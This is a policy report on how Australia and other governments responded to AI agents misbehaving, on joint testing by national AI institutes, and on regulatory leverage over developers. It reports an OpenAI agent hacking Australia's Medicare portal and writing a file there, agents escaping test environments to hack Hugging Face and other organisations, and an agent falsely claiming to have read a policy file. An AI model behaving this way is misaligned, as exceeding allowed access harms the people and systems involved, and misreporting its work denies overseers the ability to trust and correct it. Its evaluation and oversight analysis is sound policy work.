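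There was some confusion about whether the agent had only read information or had also changed something. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted on 24 September that Albanese had accused the agent of writing files to an internal server, and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But the company's email to Services Australia had mentioned "a small test file" that the model created. Both sides therefore agree that the agent wrote something, though Albanese spoke of more than one file. One small file does little harm, but an agent that can create files on a server may be able to do more serious damage.

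It is also unclear from the public record how far the agent got into each of three other government systems. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, described them as potentially compromised, while the *Guardian* later reported that the agent had accessed them.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. Several Australian AI experts called on the authorities to prosecute OpenAI, but the *Guardian* reported that the company would not face criminal penalties. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional, and nobody seems to have told the agent to break in.

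### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Services Australia staff found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the reported weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

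The institute therefore had no part in the first response, even though its staff were the government's specialists in how AI models misbehave. They could have asked why the agent had ignored the limits of its task, whether it had done the same elsewhere and whether other models might. Services Australia's security team had the narrower job of finding and fixing the weakness in the portal.

The team understandably treated the message as a report of a website fault, because OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability" and the team dealt with those every day. But the incident was also an early case of an AI agent attacking a government without instructions. OpenAI could have prevented the mistake by phoning a senior official, and the government could have made that easier by giving AI companies a number to call.

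The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the government's procedures worked well for deliberate cyber-attacks, but that officials had not designed them to recognise something new. Because nobody was sure how new this incident was, the government was slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review recommends that technical agencies share information with the coordinator and others more quickly.

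Albanese ordered the review in September. His department carried it out with the coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency), the Office of AI, the institute and Services Australia. The institute, which had heard about the incident late, was now helping to investigate it. Several of these agencies were also judging a response they had taken part in. The review criticises the government, but it criticises OpenAI more strongly, calling the company's disclosure "inadequate" in both timing and method.

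At first the government published only the recommendations. Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, told reporters that the unpublished report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". But the full text, which the department has since put on its website, warns that more incidents are likely and that even the companies do not know the full extent of the risks.

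### What the review recommended

The first of the review's 18 recommendations are for the government to work more closely with AI companies, by exchanging staff with frontier developers and dealing with an Australian taskforce that OpenAI has set up. The review also recommends that the government keep encouraging these companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" over them. A company with staff and investments in Australia has more to lose from a dispute with the government. But its investments can also give it influence over the government, because ministers who have worked hard to attract an investment may not want to fine the investor.

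The review also asks the government to consider a legal duty to report AI safety incidents by a deadline, including "misaligned behaviour", which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. A company might then have to report an agent that tried to break into a system and failed. The government would learn more from reports of both near misses and successful attacks than from reports of successful attacks alone, since near misses are probably much more common.

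Companies have good reason to hide near misses that nobody else has noticed. The review therefore suggests legal protection for developers and others who report them. This protection would resemble Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use what a company tells the cyber agencies about an attack.

A third group deals with regulation and criminal law. Officials are to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI rules and a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Prosecutors would have to show that a company was responsible for developing a model, that the model did something harmful, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. They would not need to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer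 was loaded".

OpenAI was plainly responsible for the agent in the June incident, but it is less certain that the break-in was harmful enough, given that the prime minister called its direct effects minor. The hardest question would be what counts as a reasonable step. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards reach real websites and took weeks to notice what it had done. OpenAI could reply that developers need to train and test such agents and that few people had expected this behaviour, though that defence will be weaker if a similar incident happens again.

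The rest of the review's advice is about the government itself. Agencies should rewrite their emergency plans, because AI could make many kinds of crisis more likely or more severe. They should also replace old technology, keep fewer systems on the public internet and use AI to strengthen their defences. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government had already told departments in September to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems.

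The government says it accepts all 18 recommendations, but this doesn't commit it to mandatory reporting or to changes in criminal law. The review only asks ministers to "consider" the first and departments to "consider" the second.

### OpenAI's apology

OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the break-in and its slow response. A few days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared with Anthropic before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Kwon apologised again and described new internal measures to deal with rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

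OpenAI also supported mandatory reporting. This is encouraging, but the position was easy to take because the government was already considering such a duty, and a rule covering every frontier developer would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The company's views on the deadline, the definition of an incident and the size of the fines will be a better test of its support.

The new measures are promises, and OpenAI had made similar ones before. In February, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it promised Canadian police a direct contact at the company. More than six months later, it still warned Australia through an inbox for public tip-offs. OpenAI did not break its promise to Canada, which covered dangerous users, not escaped agents. But a promise that one government obtains after a disaster may do little to help the next country that faces an incident.

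### The proposal of 10 November

On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator and for national standards with the force of law. ABC News reports that the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government is considering six duties, under which companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of a model's development and use;
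- identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards and technology change.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules. The institute would carry out the independent evaluations but stay in the industry department. Australia would keep testing and punishment in separate bodies, as Canada plans to do with its Digital Safety Commission.

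All of this was still a proposal in December 2026. The regulator had no staff or powers, and the government had not published a draft of the law, which it expects to introduce in 2027. Ministers had not said how large the penalties would be or how quickly companies would have to report. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed rules, he did not answer directly.

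Albanese had announced an Office of AI in his own department and a plan for legislated standards in July, before anyone in Canberra knew about the break-in, so the incident did not prompt the plan. Strategic Analysis' *Australia's AI complacency* criticised his speech that month for omitting the danger AI posed to the country's digital security. It cited news from the same week that two of OpenAI's most capable models had worked together in a breakout. By then, another OpenAI agent had already entered the Medicare portal.

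The break-in made the case for the plan more urgent and gave it a clear example. On 25 September, a day after the incident became public, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the laws planned for 2027 might include mandatory reporting of security breaches. The review produced the idea of a new criminal offence. It is harder to tell whether ministers would have created a separate regulator without the break-in, since standards with legal force need someone to enforce them.

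The EU and South Korea already had binding AI laws, so Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is a stretch. Australia does, however, have officials with experience imposing rules on large American technology companies. It appointed an eSafety Commissioner to regulate online harms in 2015, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

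Some of the six duties fit the June incident better than others. The duties to control models during development and to report incidents quickly closely match the two failures. Because the agent was internal, a test by the institute shortly before a model's public release might have come too late. Published safety frameworks would not have prevented the incident. Independent evaluation would help more if it covered how a company contains and monitors its agents during training, as well as what its finished models can do.

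### How far does this count against voluntary cooperation?

Australia learned about the break-in because OpenAI looked for past incidents and reported this one. There is no sign that Services Australia had noticed anything in the 84 days before the email. A company that wanted to hide the incident could probably have done so, and a legal duty to report would not have helped unless someone found out that the company had broken it. Any system for reporting AI incidents will depend partly on the honesty of developers, because they hold the records of what their agents did.

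Australia also had no specific arrangement with OpenAI, since its memorandum was with Anthropic. The government could have asked OpenAI and its rivals earlier to agree on a contact, a deadline and a list of events to report, and the companies might well have accepted. In that sense the incident tested only goodwill, not the kind of detailed agreement that supporters of voluntary cooperation would recommend.

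OpenAI did not need an agreement to know that a government would want to hear that an AI agent had entered that government's systems. Reporting it promptly would have taken little effort, but OpenAI took four weeks to send an email, and sent it to the wrong place. A better memorandum might have given OpenAI the right address, but it would not have allowed the government to penalise a company that ignored the deadline.

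The review sensibly concludes from this that cooperation should be "underpinned by requirements for prompt and detailed information sharing". It compares this with Australia's approach to cybersecurity, in which agencies work closely with companies. Exchanges of staff and research can stay voluntary because both sides gain from them, but a company usually loses by reporting bad news.

### Objections to the new regulator

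The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where evaluators and incident investigators were in the plan, and wanted the government to say what skills they would need.

The institute's budget makes this a serious problem. It has about A$7.5 million a year and already has to track new risks, advise the government and take part in international tests. Under the proposal, it would also evaluate the models of every frontier developer operating in Australia. Even the much larger British institute lost control of agents in its own tests. Without much more money, Australia's institute may have to rely on other countries' results or on evidence from the companies, which would make the legal right to evaluate a model less useful than it appears.

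Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", so the people in charge should be criminally liable. He is probably right about small fixed fines, but penalties that rise with a company's revenue, like those in Canada's bill, are harder to dismiss. Criminal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also make them slower to report incidents, because a manager who might go to prison over one will want lawyers to study it before anyone emails a government. The review's proposals to protect disclosures and to punish companies that fail to prevent harm are therefore in tension, and the government has not explained how it would combine them.

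Industry worries that the rules will go too far. When the government created the Office of AI, Nicole Quinn of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, supported guardrails but said that policy "must remain pragmatic", according to CFOtech Australia. Her company sells AI-based defences, so it has an interest in how much AI organisations use. The government's outline still gives some grounds for the concern, because a duty to report every misaligned action could overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. An agent that ignores a formatting instruction is misaligned in a sense, and a developer that runs billions of tests could find many such cases. The law will need a threshold, perhaps based on whether the agent reached or tried to reach a system outside the company.

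A regulator for AI developers would also not fix the government's own security weaknesses. Pearlman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the break-in had exposed a series of gaps in Australia's cyber defences. In October the government had to take several websites offline for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. A criminal could use an open-weight model to look for similar flaws and would not report any they found.

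## What do the institutes achieve by working together?

Institutes in different countries can run the same test on the same AI model and get quite different scores. Learning why has been the most useful result of their cooperation so far. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network published three joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models with an agreed method. The exercises taught members a lot about testing and gave small institutes practice. There is no sign that any exercise involved an unreleased frontier model.

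### Ten members and no treaty

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member. No treaty created the Network, and it has no authority over its members or over companies. It works through meetings, joint projects and published advice. Its launch in November 2024 produced a mission statement and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency.

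Members needed two attempts to change the Network's name. By mid-2025 both Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own bodies, and at a meeting in Canada that July someone proposed that the Network do the same. The head of the South Korean institute said that some members objected and the proposal failed (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members adopted the present name at a meeting in San Diego that December, and Britain became the Network's coordinator.

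According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects a closer focus on the science of measuring AI. The order of events suggests that politics also played a part, since a neutral name makes it easier for a government that dislikes talk of "safety" to remain a member. The work changed less than the name, because the joint exercises had been about measurement methods from the start.

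### One model, three scores

The first exercise was a trial run before the launch meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer; and MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The testers knew the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models, but they wanted to examine their own methods.

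On the mathematics problems, all three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Llama scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 94.8% in the British one, but 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

To find the cause, the teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They traced the difference partly to the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut off its reasoning before it reaches an answer. The other setting responsible was the method for extracting the final answer from the text, which can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.

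Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score for Llama rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test settings.

National results are only safe to compare if institutes publish their settings, and preferably their code. If Singapore had tested Llama and the United States had tested a rival model, without comparing methods, scores of 89.9% and 96.4% would have made the rival look clearly better, even though the two might have been equally good.

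The reading test raised a harder problem because the institutes' scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. Britain's institute gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's added four examples and got 77.5. The American testers spent more time on their instructions, asked the model to reason before answering and got 82.7. The institutes had to agree on what they wanted to measure before they could agree on a score. A tester who wants to know what a determined user could get from a model should use the American approach, while one who wants to know what ordinary users will see might prefer the British one.

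### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise and published its first results in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether another AI model can be trusted to mark the answers.

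The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests. An AI judge, and then people who knew the language, marked each answer as acceptable or not. Where they disagreed, the human mark counted.

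On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report names both models but does not identify which got which score. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, generally within 10 to 15 percentage points, but on privacy the English results were worse. Both models' results were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

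The AI judge was a bigger problem than these averages suggest. In one prompt, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

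The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. If all the Japanese disagreements had gone in the same direction, an institute that relied on the judge alone would have misstated the model's score by almost 19 points. That is more than the usual gap between English and the other languages, so whether the judge or a human marks the answers could affect the score more than the language being tested.

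Translation also caused problems. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts about breaking the law did not describe anything illegal in Canada. One concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired there in 2016. A model that refused to help would have looked safe even though the request was lawful. The team recommended taking local law and culture into account when writing future tests.

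The results are rough because they come from one run per language and most languages had only a few markers. But few institutes could have done this work alone, because it needed people who could judge whether an answer in Telugu or Farsi was dangerous. The members found these people among their own staff and partners.

### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The same nine members carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, and published it to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

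For Singapore's half, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They dropped Cantonese and Malay from the previous list and added Hindi. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money to a stranger. A third group contained a risk the user had not noticed, such as a password in a batch of posts the agent was supposed to publish. The agents' tools were simulated, so the agents could not affect real people.

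Depending on the language, the larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. An agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work its tools, so these rates are less alarming than they look next to those for chatbots in the second exercise. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. With only 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about eight points in either direction, which is enough to account for many of the differences between languages.

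AI judges were even less reliable here. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. So an institute cannot correct an AI judge by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two sets of puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, but one model did worse when the testers raised its "temperature", which makes answers more random.

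The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Under the standard instructions, the better model solved about 68% of one set, Intercode, and about 11% of the other, Cybench. Two institutes that each used only one set might have given ministers opposite advice about whether to worry about the model's hacking ability.

The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Reading the records of failed attempts takes a lot of staff time, and members from Kenya, Canada and South Korea shared the analysis.

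### South Korea and Singapore run the same test twice

The third exercise showed that agents sometimes mishandle private data even when nobody attacks them. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes followed this up on their own by designing routine office and customer-service tasks in which an agent could leak such data. In one, an agent welcomes a new employee and has to keep personal details out of the wrong emails.

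The two institutes agreed on the scenarios, the three models and the marking criteria, but each built its own version of the test. Each ran eleven scenarios ten times with every model, or 660 runs in all. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing:

| Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
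|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 2.1% | 0% |

The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups, including the software that connects a model to its tools. Each institute had a second AI model play the user. In the Korean version, for example, the agent had to call a special tool to ask the user something, while Singapore's software gave the agent and the user alternate turns (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

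Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, so either laboratory's results were a good guide to how the models compared. But the scores differed enough between the two countries that, if both governments had required agents to succeed in 30% of runs, Model A would have been legal in Singapore and banned in South Korea.

The safety scores could also mislead. In South Korea's runs, Model C met 59.6% of the safety conditions that the testers could check, and Model B met 59.5%. But Model C met only 7% of the conditions for doing the job correctly, and because it failed so often, 82% of the safety conditions never came into play. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it. The institutes therefore recommend measuring safety and ability separately, and reporting how often a test gave the agent a real chance to do harm.

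They also saw behaviour that a score would not show. One agent could not open the file with the company's data-sharing rules. It claimed to have read the file, invented a policy and followed it. In their full report of June 2026, which covers twelve tasks, Baek and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine everything an agent did, because an agent may leak data before giving a good final answer.

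### From joint tests to written advice

Two members carried out this project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) records no published exercise by the whole Network after July 2025. In 2026, the Network mostly produced written advice.

In February it published eight points of agreement, including setting clear objectives, making tests repeatable and stating how uncertain the results are. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions members had not settled, such as how much to standardise test reports. Several institutes then wrote short papers on these questions. France's INESIA, for instance, advised testers with little money to ask first what decision the results would inform, and to start with quick checks. INESIA gave this advice five months before it published test results of its own.

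The Network (NAAIMES) finished its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide addresses the problem from the 2024 reading test. It says institutes should mark answers in the same way whenever they compare models. They may give models different instructions to find out the most that each can do, but they should record every change. Testers should also check an AI judge against human markers on a sample of answers.

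These rules would have prevented some of the confusion in the early exercises. But the guide leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, which are the main ways of measuring the most serious risks. Three months before the guide appeared, a model had already completed every step of a break-in on one of Britain's simulated company networks. The members plan to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

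### What outsiders contributed

Outside researchers supplied most of the test material. The prompts for the second exercise came from Meta, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and MLCommons, a benchmarking group with members in industry and universities. For the third, the institutes adapted existing research benchmarks, and Kenya added ten new fraud tasks.

Researchers also did some of the testing. Australia took part in both of the 2025 exercises before it announced an institute. It relied on Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). For the agent tests, it added the Gradient Institute and two private firms, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs (same department, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). A government can evidently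 join this kind of work quickly if it has good researchers to call on.

AI companies contributed less. Meta, Google and Mistral had released models that the institutes could download without asking, and company staff joined the discussions in San Diego and Seoul. Institutes have cooperated on unreleased models only outside the Network. In 2024 the American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

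### Agreements between pairs of countries

In 2026 several members also made agreements with one another. Most of what these contain is still a plan:

| Agreement | Date in 2026 | Stated aims | Earlier joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Canada | March | Share information, do joint research, exchange staff | Research on AI-generated content |
| Australia–UK | May | Share information, do joint research, support the Network | Hacking tests in the third exercise |
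| Canada–South Korea | July | Share information on risks, methods and tests | Analysis of those hacking tests |
| UK–Canada (renewal) | October | Align standards, share sensitive information, explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Funding for alignment research |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) sets out the first of these in full. The two governments gave themselves 180 days to write a workplan, which put the deadline around the start of September. Each pays its own costs. The memorandum has no legal force, but a government must give six months' notice to leave. The British and Australian memoranda with AI companies require no notice. The department says the Australia-Canada memorandum builds on the two countries' earlier work on the risks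 of AI-generated content.

The memorandum does not authorise either side to share classified information. This is a serious gap for weapons-related tests, which rely on government secrets. Australia and Canada could still share such information by other routes, since both belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, New Zealand and the United States.

When Australia and Britain announced their agreement on 25 May, the Australian institute was "currently being established", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain therefore had much more to offer at first. The Canadian and South Korean institutes were better matched. They promised to exchange information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to Canada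 NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The wording closely follows that of Canada's earlier agreement with Australia.

The UK–Canada partnership is the oldest of the four, so it gives the best idea of what happens to such promises. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* (2024), the two governments said they would "put measures in place" for staff to work at each other's institutes and would share computing resources. More than two years later, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes them as "exploring staff exchanges". Some exchanges may have taken place in between, but the new wording is weaker than the old.

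Money has moved between the institutes faster than people have. Canada pledged its share of the Alignment Project's funding in 2025, as BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported, and the grants followed in February 2026. The renewed partnership also goes further on secret information than the Australia–Canada memorandum does, because it provides for sending sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels.

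National standards bodies have also started to cooperate. In June 2026, those of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a memorandum to gain more say over international AI rules, according to *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026).

### What a small institute gains, and what stays out of reach

Joint exercises let a new institute gain experience before companies trust it, because the members practise on models that need no special permission. The members also share the work. For the third exercise they translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and each member then marked the answers in one to three languages. The exercise included Hindi and Telugu, two of India's largest languages, even though India does not belong to the Network.

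South Korea's experience suggests the practice helps. In the second exercise, its staff mainly translated prompts and marked answers. In the third, they ran extra tests of their own, and half a year later they had built a complete agent test to compare with Singapore's. South Korea already had a capable state laboratory, so a poorer member might not progress as fast.

The members' roles are still very unequal. Singapore ran the main language tests and led the analysis in both 2025 exercises, and only three members ran the hacking tests. A country that mostly translates and marks will learn to recognise a bad answer, but it won't learn how to run a large evaluation or contain a dangerous agent. It also has less say over which risks the group tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records separately who designed each exercise and who ran the models, because a country can take part without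 doing either.

Companies' confidentiality terms also limit what the institutes can share. Britain's institute can test some models before release because their developers trust it, but that trust does not extend to Kenya or Australia. If British testers found a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model, they could probably warn an ally in general terms, but they might need the developer's agreement before sharing details. The Australia–Canada memorandum does not give either institute access to a model that a company has opened only to the other. Adan and colleagues warned that wider sharing could also make developers less willing to allow tests.

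The United States has become less active in the joint tests. It helped lead the first exercise but was absent from the third. The published account of the second does not list it as a participant either, although *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts it as missing only the third. It is still a member of the Network, which based its 2026 guide partly on advice from NIST. The country's absence from the tests matters because the American body has its own access to unreleased models from the companies that build most of them. The other nine members ran the third exercise without American testers, but for the harder set of hacking puzzles they used software that the American body had written and made public.

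## How much influence can a middle power have over foreign AI developers?

A middle power acting alone can sometimes get information from a foreign AI developer, and perhaps a chance to test its models, but it has little say over what the company builds next. The European Union has more influence, because few companies want to lose a market of about 450 million people and because the EU has been able to fine them since August 2026. Middle powers also have things that developers need, such as land, electricity, public contracts and parts for making chips. But a country that withheld these could easily hurt itself more than the company.

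### Why the size of the market matters

A government can make safety duties a condition of doing business in its country. A company then has to weigh the cost of complying against what it would lose by leaving.

The EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. For a developer that makes 20% of its sales in the EU, that equals about eight weeks of its sales there. If the developer makes 1% of its sales in a smaller country with the same rule, the fine would equal three years of sales there, and the company might prefer to leave. The country could set a lower fine, but a rich company might pay it and carry on. South Korea has not yet tested this, because the fines in its AI Basic Act are on hold.

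A large market can also affect how companies build models for everyone else. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a company may follow European rules everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Leicht accepts in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that conditions for entering an important market can therefore work as rules on development. But he expects developers to enlist the US government whenever European rules become a real burden.

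### What the European Commission can do

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles enforcement. According to The Next Web, the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

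Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in turn:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information about a model |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can include its source code |
| 93 | Require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

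The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A company can also be fined just for refusing to provide information.

In practice, the AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission calls its first choice. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This resembles how Britain and Australia cooperate with developers, except that under Article 93 the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding.

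The EU's main weakness is a shortage of people. The right to examine a model's source code is of little use without people who know what to look for. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small, and cited a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission has since added outside help. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

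### The agents that left their test environments

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three other organisations.

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It first used these powers a few weeks after the incidents to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. Australia had no such law and was still waiting to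 hear about the break-in at its Medicare portal.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In them, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's ministers had to negotiate for weeks over what OpenAI would show them, whereas the Commission could send a list of questions and threaten a fine.

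Both companies have replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. By 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation, and it said it was still assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not cover the two incidents. It exempts research, and both took place during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the main legal question. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have strong powers over finished models but few over the testing stage, when these agents escaped. Australia's proposed regulator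 might avoid this gap, because it would cover every stage of development if Parliament passes the law as ministers have described it.

So far, the EU has shown that a law can make American companies answer questions, but not that it can make them change how they test or train their models. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened cases against X within months of gaining its powers and later against TikTok and Meta, but fined no one in the first year.

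### Data centres, public contracts and testing skill

Frontier developers need sites and electricity for data centres, and a government could ask for safety commitments in return. Australia has come close to doing this. Anthropic agreed to follow Australia's expectations for data centres, but their memorandum does not make investment depend on letting Australia's institute test a model.

Timing makes this kind of bargaining difficult. Before a company builds a data centre, it can take the project to a country with fewer conditions. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot move it, so the government has more leverage, but new demands could deter the next investor. Governments also compete for these projects, and a government that is paying to attract a data centre is badly placed to impose conditions on it. Brookings describes EU member states arguing over which of them will host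 new computing centres, while the EU and national governments offer up to €10 billion to get them built.

Governments also buy a lot of software, and could refuse to buy any model that their own institute had not tested before release. France has used its purchasing power by ordering civil servants to replace ChatGPT with a French model, but that was not a way to get OpenAI's models tested. One government's contracts may be too small to influence a company with customers worldwide, so RUSI proposes that Britain and Canada buy together and use the same standards. A joint rule would put more pressure on developers, though ministries that needed the best available model would press for exceptions.

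Britain has used skill more than any other source of influence. Its testers find flaws that companies want to fix, so developers have a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it. This influence lasts only while the testers are better than the alternatives. Even with it, the US government could still put them at the back of the queue for 17 days in September 2026.

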